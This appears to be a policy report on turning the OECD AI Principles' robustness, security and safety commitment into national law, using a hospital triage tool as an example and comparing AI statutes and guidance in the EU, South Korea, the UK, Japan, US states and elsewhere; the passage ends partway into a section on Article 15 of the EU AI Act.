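# Putting the OECD AI Principles' robustness, security and safety commitment into national policy

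## What the OECD commitment says and what it leaves to governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body in which 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. In May 2019 its Council adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments' own policies. The OECD calls all ten the OECD AI Principles. Under Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk for as long as they exist. In 2024 the OECD added that there should be some means of overriding, repairing or retiring a system that goes wrong.

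The Recommendation is not law, and it sets no tests, numerical thresholds or deadlines for the companies and public bodies that use AI. A government that signs up to Principle 1.4 has to supply these itself, starting from the principle's three short clauses.

### Who signed, and what signing means

The OECD drafted the principles quickly. According to the background note in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

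A government that signs up is an adherent, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The first 42 adherents were the 36 countries that were then members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). The United States signed and China did not (Agence Europe, *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*). By December 2023, the adherents included 38 members and eight non-members, among them Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine, according to the OECD's (2024) report to its Council on the Recommendation's first five years. The European Union brought the total to 47. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported ten non-member adherents. That makes 48 in total if the EU is one of the ten, although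 the OECD's overview page still lists 47.

In June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, attached to their statement a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 (2019) described them as non-binding, supported the five principles, and only took note of the five recommendations to governments. G20 digital ministers later supported both the principles and the recommendations, in a declaration that Eye of Riyadh published under the title *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, but each member promised to advance them only "in accordance with national priorities". The 2019 annex reproduces Principle 1.4 as it stood that year, before the OECD added anything about overriding or shutting down a system, so a country that cites the G20 principles is citing a different commitment from one that cites the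 current OECD text.

The OECD AI Principles are set out in a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to implement. An OECD Decision, by contrast, binds every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts it. A government that does nothing to implement the Recommendation breaks no law, and the text provides for no complaints or penalties. The Recommendation does require the digital policy committee to report to the Council on implementation by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and at least every ten years after that.

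The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post on the 2024 update, defends this arrangement by arguing that countries differ in culture and capacity and need to adapt the principles at a pace they can manage. It adds that adoption is a strong commitment to act, often by amending existing law or writing new law. This argument is reasonable for a text that has to suit both Germany and Peru, but the drawback is that two adherents can each claim to honour Principle 1.4 while requiring quite different things of the same product.

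### Three ways for a hospital tool to fail

Robustness, security and safety are easy to confuse. We can distinguish them using a hypothetical hospital that uses an AI tool to rank patients arriving in its emergency department by urgency.

The hospital replaces its bedside monitors. The tool's developers trained it on readings from the old monitors, and the new ones report blood oxygen slightly differently, so the tool begins to rank breathless patients too low. Nobody has attacked the tool or changed its software, but it lacks robustness, the ability of a system to keep working properly under adverse or changed conditions.

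Security means protection against deliberate attack, tampering or theft. It would fail if the hospital kept its old monitors but an intruder got into its network and altered the records the tool reads, so that chosen patients moved up the queue. An intruder who only copied the model would also breach security, even if every ranking stayed correct.

The last case involves neither new monitors nor an intruder. The tool recommends a two-hour wait for a woman whose heart attack has unusual symptoms, and a busy nurse follows the recommendation. This is a matter of safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk of harm in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. One bad recommendation does not prove the tool unsafe, since experienced nurses also misjudge patients. The hospital needs to know how often such errors happen, how bad they are, and whether anything catches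 them before a patient suffers.

The categories overlap, since the intruder who reorders the queue creates a safety problem as well as a security one. *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD's explanatory page on the commitment, gives the similar example of cars and home appliances, which can become dangerous when their digital security is poor. The page also includes digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system should withstand. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Checking the tool again after an equipment change, for example, will not keep an intruder out.

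### The lifecycle and the people in it

Principle 1.4 applies throughout the "AI system lifecycle", which the Recommendation defines as a set of phases:

- planning and design
- collecting and processing data
- building a model, or adapting an existing one to a specific task
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- making the system available for use
- operating and monitoring it
- retiring it

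The phases often repeat and need not come in this order. For example, a hospital that retrains its triage tool on data from the new monitors returns to the data phase while the old version is still ranking patients. The 2019 definition had four broader phases and treated retirement only as a decision that might come during operation. The OECD considered the 2024 version clearer but the same in substance. Listing retirement as a phase does, however, make it something to plan for.

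"AI actors" are everyone with an active role in the lifecycle, including organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI. "Stakeholders" are a wider group that also includes the people a system affects. The company that built the triage tool and the hospital that uses it are both AI actors, while the patient is only a stakeholder. The Recommendation calls on AI actors to apply the principles "according to their respective roles" but does not divide the work among them. Laws usually do, most often between the provider and the deployer. The provider, here the company, is the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service. The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

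### Principle 1.4, clause by clause

Clause (a) covers "conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". A provider of the triage tool is therefore responsible for more than the uses described in its manual. If nurses predictably start using the tool to decide whom to send home, the clause covers that as foreseeable misuse. "Other adverse conditions", at least on its face, is not limited to foreseeable ones. Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, also covers deliberate misuse and uses outside the intended purpose, so a ministry that wants the OECD's whole position on misuse has to read both that principle and clause (a).

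In those conditions systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risk. The commitment depends on what "unreasonable" means, and the Recommendation does not define it, though it plainly does not require zero risk. The explanatory page refers readers to existing law, such as consumer protection rules that already identify unreasonable safety risks, and says governments must consult stakeholders and decide how far those rules apply to AI. The OECD also accepts there that protection costs money and that some risks call for a higher standard of prevention than others. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest question, which risks are unreasonable, to the governments that signed. Consumer law has long experience with products such as toasters but much less with tools that advise professionals, who may or may not follow the advice.

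Clause (b) was added in 2024. It calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that people or other systems can override, repair or decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. Either trigger is enough, so the hospital need not wait for evidence of harm if the tool starts behaving oddly. "Undue" harm is undefined, as is "unreasonable" risk, and the clause does not specify who decides which behaviour is undesired. The clause came out of the debate about loss of human control over AI systems, which the OECD's 2024 report traces to the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. The report proposed that systems could be decommissioned "as needed"; the adopted text has "safely as needed". The added word matters in practice because switching off a triage tool at the busiest hour of the night, with no paper procedure to fall back on,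 could hurt more patients than leaving it on.

The operative wording of clause (b) does not say that a human must do the overriding, so an automatic cut-out that no person touches could satisfy it. The background note printed in front of the Recommendation describes the 2024 change as ensuring that systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned "safely by human interaction", but the clause itself does not include "by human interaction". The OECD warns that additional material such as this note does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. The textual basis for a human role is in Principle 1.2, which lists "capacity for human agency and oversight" among the safeguards AI actors should put in place. The OECD (2026) also placed human oversight under Principle 1.2 in its submission to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process.

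Clause (c), also from 2024, calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity "where technically feasible", with respect for freedom of expression. It responds to generative AI and the spread of convincing false content, which the OECD linked to people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and plural sources. The clause is a little different from the others, because a text generator can be robust against faults, secure against intruders and unlikely to injure its user, and still produce large amounts of false content during an election campaign. Clause (c) may be the starting point for a regulator of chatbots, but a regulator of hospital software will rarely need it.

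### Two provisions that moved to Principle 1.5

The 2024 revision also moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5, on accountability. Clauses (b) and (c) of Principle 1.4 had covered them in the 2019 text.

| Subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to avoid | 1.4(a): "unreasonable safety risk" | 1.4(a): "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
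| Override, repair, decommissioning | None | 1.4(b) |
| Information integrity | None | 1.4(c) |
| Traceability | 1.4(b) | 1.5(b), almost unchanged |
| Risk management | 1.4(c), covering privacy, digital security, safety and bias | 1.5(c), with responsible business conduct, co-operation with suppliers and users, and labour and intellectual property rights added |

Traceability means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given output. The records may describe where data came from and how the developers cleaned it without including the data themselves. Risk management means continuously identifying, assessing and reducing risks at every phase of the lifecycle. If the triage tool starts to misrank patients, the hospital can use its traceability records to connect the change to the week the monitors arrived. As part of risk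 management, someone should already have been checking for such changes.

The OECD's reason for the move was that both practices serve all the principles, not just safety. A record of training data helps with a discrimination complaint as much as with a safety investigation. That is reasonable, but the current Principle 1.4 gives no person or organisation a duty to do anything. The subjects of its sentences are "AI systems" and "mechanisms", whereas the 2019 version twice had "AI actors should". Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles, so anyone who reads 1.4 alone finds a description of a good system and nobody responsible for it. The Recommendation stresses that the principles are complementary and should be considered as a whole.

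The move also changes how many national requirements count under each principle. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement to the principles and had to redo the matching. Requirements on risk assessment, management and monitoring went to Principle 1.5, whose share of the total rose by 8 percent to 32 percent, while the share under Principle 1.4 fell by 7 percent. In Canada the share under Principle 1.4 fell by 19 percent, although no Canadian rule had changed. A count of national laws under the "safety" heading will therefore depend on which edition of the principles it uses.

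The OECD has not fully updated its explanatory page to match the 2024 revision. The page prints the 2024 clauses at the top, but the rationale below them still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways the Recommendation highlights to keep systems robust, secure and safe. The page does not comment on override or information integrity. Its advice on traceability and risk management is still useful, but officials should cite Principle 1.5 as the source of those two duties.

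### The decisions left open

The Recommendation does not limit Principle 1.4 to important systems. Its definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, so it includes both the triage tool and a film recommender. Phrases like "as appropriate" leave room for governments to treat the two differently but don't specify where to draw the line. Governments' approaches already vary widely. As examples of how adherents implement the principle, the OECD listed Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions by federal institutions alongside laws on self-driving cars in Austria, Japan and several other countries.

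After choosing the systems, a government has to decide how much risk is too much. For the triage tool, it might set a maximum rate of missed emergencies, require the tool to do no worse than nurses working without it, or require only a documented judgement by the provider that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each is a defensible reading of "unreasonable", but they would allow different products into the hospital.

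The Recommendation includes testing in the lifecycle but does not specify who must do it. The provider could test its own tool, the hospital could repeat the tests on its own patients, or an independent laboratory could test the tool before any sale. The Recommendation also does not specify whether anyone must see the results.

The commitment also contains no duty to report failures. Traceability should enable "responses to inquiry", but somebody must already know enough to inquire. National law determines whether the hospital must tell a regulator about the misranked patients, how soon, and whether it must do so even if a nurse caught every error in time. The OECD has acknowledged that fragmented national definitions, risk classes and reporting requirements can raise compliance costs, complicate deployment across borders and make risk mitigation less effective.

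The Recommendation designates no regulator to enforce the commitment and does not ask governments to create one. Under Principle 2.3, governments should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate", to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. A medical devices agency, a data protection authority or a new AI office could each oversee the triage tool. If a government gives the job to none of them, the vendor and the hospital are left to check the tool themselves.

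## Choosing the legal form and deciding who is bound

A government that wants to give Principle 1.4 legal force can pass a general AI statute, as the European Union and South Korea have done. Canada tried to do the same and failed. A government can also have existing regulators apply common principles, as Britain does, or combine a law promoting AI with voluntary guidance, as Japan does. California and New York regulate only the companies that train the most powerful models. The choice determines whether anyone has a new legal duty to keep, for example, a hospital's triage tool working properly, and the consequences of neglecting that duty.

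Each law also needs a test to determine whom it binds. A use test covers systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or medical care. A computation test covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations or FLOPs. A revenue test exempts smaller companies. These tests cover very different products. Training a purpose-built triage tool takes far fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so a computation test with that threshold will almost never cover it, even if it harms many patients. A use test that lists medical care will cover the tool, but may miss a powerful general-purpose model that nobody has yet put to a listed use.

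| Instrument | Who is bound | Threshold | Date of application | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers; deployers to a lesser extent | Listed uses (Annex III) or listed product laws (Annex I) | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
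| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers | All such models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOPs | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services containing it | Listed high-impact uses; generative AI; advanced systems above 10²⁶ FLOPs that meet further criteria | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
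| United Kingdom, 2023 principles | Nobody directly | None | March 2023, as policy | Existing regulators | Whatever existing law provides |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Government; businesses must try to co-operate | None | In full from 1 September 2025 | None; a cabinet-level headquarters coordinates | None |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
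| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs and revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Canada, AIDA (failed) | Businesses responsible for high-impact systems | Uses that later regulations would define | Never; lapsed January 2025 | Minister, with a data commissioner | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the gravest offences |
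| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Developers, distributors and users of AI in business or government | Risk category | Senate passed it in December 2024; still in the lower house at the end of 2025 | Data protection authority as coordinator | R$50 million or 2% of revenue |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Public availability; extra duties for services that can sway opinion | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Penalties under cybersecurity, data and privacy law; suspension |

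Laws that look alike can differ widely in which models they cover and how large their fines are. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, while California's law does not cover that model. The EU could fine a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to 3 percent of that turnover, or €300 million. California could fine the same company $1 million for a violation, and South Korea about $21,000.

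### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive high-risk uses, such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and emergency patient triage. AI is also high-risk when it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess under the product laws listed in Annex I. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, which makes it the EU's nearest counterpart to Principle 1.4(a).

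The Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the first deadline and postponed both. The Annex III duties now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

According to the recitals to the Omnibus, the EU postponed the original date because the technical standards and guidance that providers would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise providers. Member states were partly responsible, since the original Act had given them until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs without good justification. The European Commission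 had also consulted the public and a panel of small and medium-sized companies to find out where the Act was causing difficulty.

The Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025 would have let the Annex III duties start before December 2027 if the Commission decided that adequate compliance tools were available, according to agentliability-eu. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, and the adopted text has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless the EU postpones them again. A recital says the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time, but recitals do not bind it.

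The date on which the rules apply to the triage tool is not entirely clear. As an emergency triage system it falls under Annex III, but it may also be a medical device under Annex I. If it is both, the provider follows the medical-device assessment procedure under the Omnibus, while the article on application dates has no separate rule for systems in both groups. A cautious provider would work to the earlier date.

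A tool already on sale may remain exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to existing systems only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. The recitals explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model, it can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed against Article 15, if the first unit went on sale before the duties began. The exemption has a sensible reason, since retrofitting every old product would be expensive, but it also rewards providers for leaving old designs unchanged.

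The Omnibus narrowed some duties permanently. It moved machinery from the Act's main requirements to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent AI safety rules that apply by 2 August 2028. It also lets the Commission waive individual high-risk requirements where product law gives equal protection. The definition of "safety component" now excludes functions that only add convenience or efficiency, although a component whose failure would endanger people still counts. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI knowledge, but they now have to support that knowledge instead.

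The same regulation added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. They can cover a system even if its provider never intended such use, provided that the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. This is one of the few cases in which the EU already enforces something like Principle 1.4's "foreseeable use or misuse" against AI systems in general.

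The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose AI models, whose providers have had duties since August 2025. Providers of models that pose systemic risk have additional duties, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks and protecting it against theft. The European Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, which include refusing the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

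### What the AI Office gained

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made it the sole supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. A chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model would normally belong to this group. The second group consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one.

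Exceptions apply where a specialised authority is already in charge. National authorities still supervise AI in products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and certain systems of police, border agencies and financial institutions. The Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group, so a hospital that buys its triage tool answers to its national authority.

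Within its field the AI Office can now:

- demand information and access to an AI system, and order a company to keep relevant data
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms
- make a company's promises to fix a problem legally binding
- fine companies, and recover the cost of investigating those it finds in breach
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until a company complies

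Serious incident reports about these systems go to the AI Office too. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment the systems need before sale, though it must entrust the work to independent assessment bodies. If a national authority suspects a breach within the Office's remit, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

Centralisation should prevent 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, but it also makes oversight depend on one office acting. The Omnibus says the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but makes this subject to the ordinary budget procedure and gives no figure for staff or money.

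### South Korea's broad law and light penalties

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act binds businesses that develop AI and businesses that offer products or services incorporating it. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that these two groups do not match the EU's providers and deployers. The Act clearly covers the company selling the triage tool. It is harder to say whether a hospital that uses the tool on its own patients is offering a service that incorporates AI.

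"High-impact AI" is the Korean counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists ten areas of use, including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, and lets the president add others by decree. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Businesses offering such systems must manage risks, protect users, explain results, provide for human oversight and keep records.

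The government interprets the category far more narrowly than the list suggests. According to the news agency AJP, the government said that only vehicles at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over, currently met the threshold. Under that interpretation, the triage tool is not covered, presumably because a nurse still makes the decision, even though the list includes both health care and medical devices.

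The Act also has a computation test. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria for advanced systems: training computation above 10²⁶ FLOPs, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Operators of these systems may have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they pass any of several size thresholds, such as a million average daily users in South Korea.

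The Ministry of Science and ICT handles enforcement and can order a business to suspend a dangerous service. Its fines are small and cover a few failings: not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list a missing risk management plan among them, so the ministry would have to order the business to produce one and could fine it only for ignoring that order.

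Even that route is mostly closed for now. The ministry has deferred fines for at least a year, and the law firm Shin & Kim notes that the grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders. The International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties themselves. Critics see little difference between suspending the duties and deferring their enforcement. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

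Guidance has not removed the uncertainty either. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact. Legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make businesses set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

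### Principles and promotion in the United Kingdom and Japan

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave regulators five principles. The first, "safety, security and robustness", nearly matches the heading of Principle 1.4. Parliament did not enact the principles, so each regulator applies them within its existing powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency would deal with the triage tool if it counts as a medical device, and the Information Commissioner would deal with its use of patient data. Any penalties would come from medical-device and data protection law.

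An agency that has spent decades on medical devices is well placed to judge what error rate to allow in a triage tool. Products with no such agency are less well covered. British equality and data protection law both apply to software that ranks job applicants, for example, but no regulator is responsible for checking that it works before employers rely on it. The white paper considered giving regulators a statutory duty to have regard to the principles, but deferred the decision. In July 2024 a new government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

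Japan chose a statute with almost no obligations for companies. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act took full effect on 1 September that year. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan. Businesses must try to co-operate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act provides no fines. The government sets out its detailed expectations of businesses in its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business.

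The statute gives the government a legal basis for asking questions, which a white paper does not. If the government finds an answer unsatisfactory, it can only offer advice and, perhaps, embarrass the respondent. As in Britain, a triage tool that qualifies as a medical device must still comply with medical device law.

### Laws for frontier developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to frontier developers since 1 January 2026. These are developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. All of them must publish certain information when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework explaining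 how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

The state requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, but does not specify in any detail what a safe one contains. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which is an improvement over a corporate blog post. A company that promises little is bound to little, though competitors, customers and journalists can read what it promised.

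Under the revenue test, a new laboratory with billions in investment but few customers could train a model as powerful as any on the market and avoid most of the law, including the penalties, until its revenue reached the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. No other American text came as close to turning the OECD's word "unreasonable" into a legal test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that it be amended to remove the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial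 Services will oversee developers.

### The federal position in the United States

No US federal statute imposes general safety duties on AI developers, but federal agencies still apply older laws. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can regulate a triage tool as a medical device. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports that the Trump administration chose a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that an executive order required the framework by 1 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, whether or not their developers release them openly.

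The administration has also tried to limit state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal for a ten-year moratorium.

Two more attempts followed in 2026. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would cover state laws on AI development, so it would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections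 for Three Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the 269-page draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. This bill too would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published any text by 14 September.

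Until Congress passes one of these bills, companies must comply with state laws that Congress may later override. Frontier developers can probably tolerate this uncertainty, because California and New York now impose much the same requirements. It is harder on the states, which must decide whether to hire staff for an office that may lose its function.

### Bills that failed or stalled

Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have bound businesses responsible for high-impact systems, but it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing whom it covered, and that the planned commissioner would report to the same ministry that promotes the AI industry. The government offered a list of high-impact uses in late 2023. C-27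 was still in committee when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill.

Canada still has binding rules on automated decisions by federal institutions, but for private companies it relies on existing law and a 2023 voluntary code for generative AI. AIDA's failure shows one drawback of leaving the details of a law to regulations. Doing so can make the law quicker to write and easier to update, but legislators and companies have less reason to support a bill when they can't tell what it will cover.

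Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338 of 2023, in December 2024. The bill resembles the EU's AI Act. It bans some uses, defines a high-risk category and sets fines of up to R$50 million or 2 percent of revenue for each violation. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee to examine the bill in 2025 but did not vote on it that year.

### China's binding rules outside the Recommendation

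China does not adhere to the OECD AI Principles, but it had binding AI rules earlier than most countries that do. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter.

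These duties overlap only in part with Principle 1.4, so having binding rules does not by itself fulfil the OECD commitment. The duties cover security and intervention when a system misbehaves, but "illegal content" includes political speech that the OECD text would protect because it respects freedom of expression. The measures also exempt systems that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a triage tool for hospital staff would instead fall under the rules for medical devices.

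### Binding duties or flexible ones

The case for binding duties rests on comparability and enforcement. If two countries hold providers to the same written requirement, a buyer or a foreign regulator can compare the results, which is hard to do when each provider interprets a principle for itself. The EU lists "uniform application" among the aims of the Omnibus, and OpenAI and Anthropic made a related argument when, according to Axios, they asked Washington for "an equal playing field". Enforcement matters most when safety costs money, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, and a regulator with no power to inspect may never find out. Klobuchar has taken this side in the Senate talks, insisting that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

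The British and Japanese governments, much of the technology industry and some think tanks favour flexibility. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praised the ambition of South Korea's law in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) but warned that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, commended South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. AWS also complained that differing national rules discourage investment. That is a good argument for common international standards, but not for voluntary rules in particular, since voluntary guidance can also differ between countries.

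The evidence on speed supports the flexible approach. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Regulators could use Britain's principles on the day they were published. This comparison somewhat overstates Britain's advantage, because its principles created no duty that a company could breach. Still, a law whose duties are delayed until standards are ready protects nobody in the meantime, and the technology has changed a great deal since 2021.

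The better legal form depends on the sector. On the Korean government's narrow reading of its own law, none of the AI-specific instruments in the table yet requires the triage tool to be robust as of December 2026. Medical-device law already applies to such tools in many of the same countries, so existing regulators have so far done more for hospitals than the new statutes have. The new statutes have done more for general-purpose models, which had no regulator of their own before the EU and California legislated. A ministry could reasonably leave medical software to the medical regulator and use a new statute for products that nobody supervises.

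Even the EU has eased its rules because of their cost to small firms. The Omnibus extended several concessions to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines as those with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For breaches of most duties, their maximum fine is now the lower of the two figures in the Act instead of the higher. A company with turnover of €100 million therefore faces a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million. Lower fines and simpler paperwork are a fair response to limited means. Exempting small firms from the safety requirements themselves would be harder to defend, because a patient whom the triage tool ranks too low is in the same danger whatever the vendor's size.

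## Turning robustness and security into technical requirements

To test a triage tool for robustness, engineers need to know which disturbances it must withstand, how far its performance may fall, and what should happen when it fails. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific on this than Principle 1.4, but it sets no numerical requirements. The EU left the detail to technical standards, and the one on robustness is unfinished.

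### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*). The systems must also perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It sets no deadline, and encouraging a benchmark is a much lighter duty than producing one.

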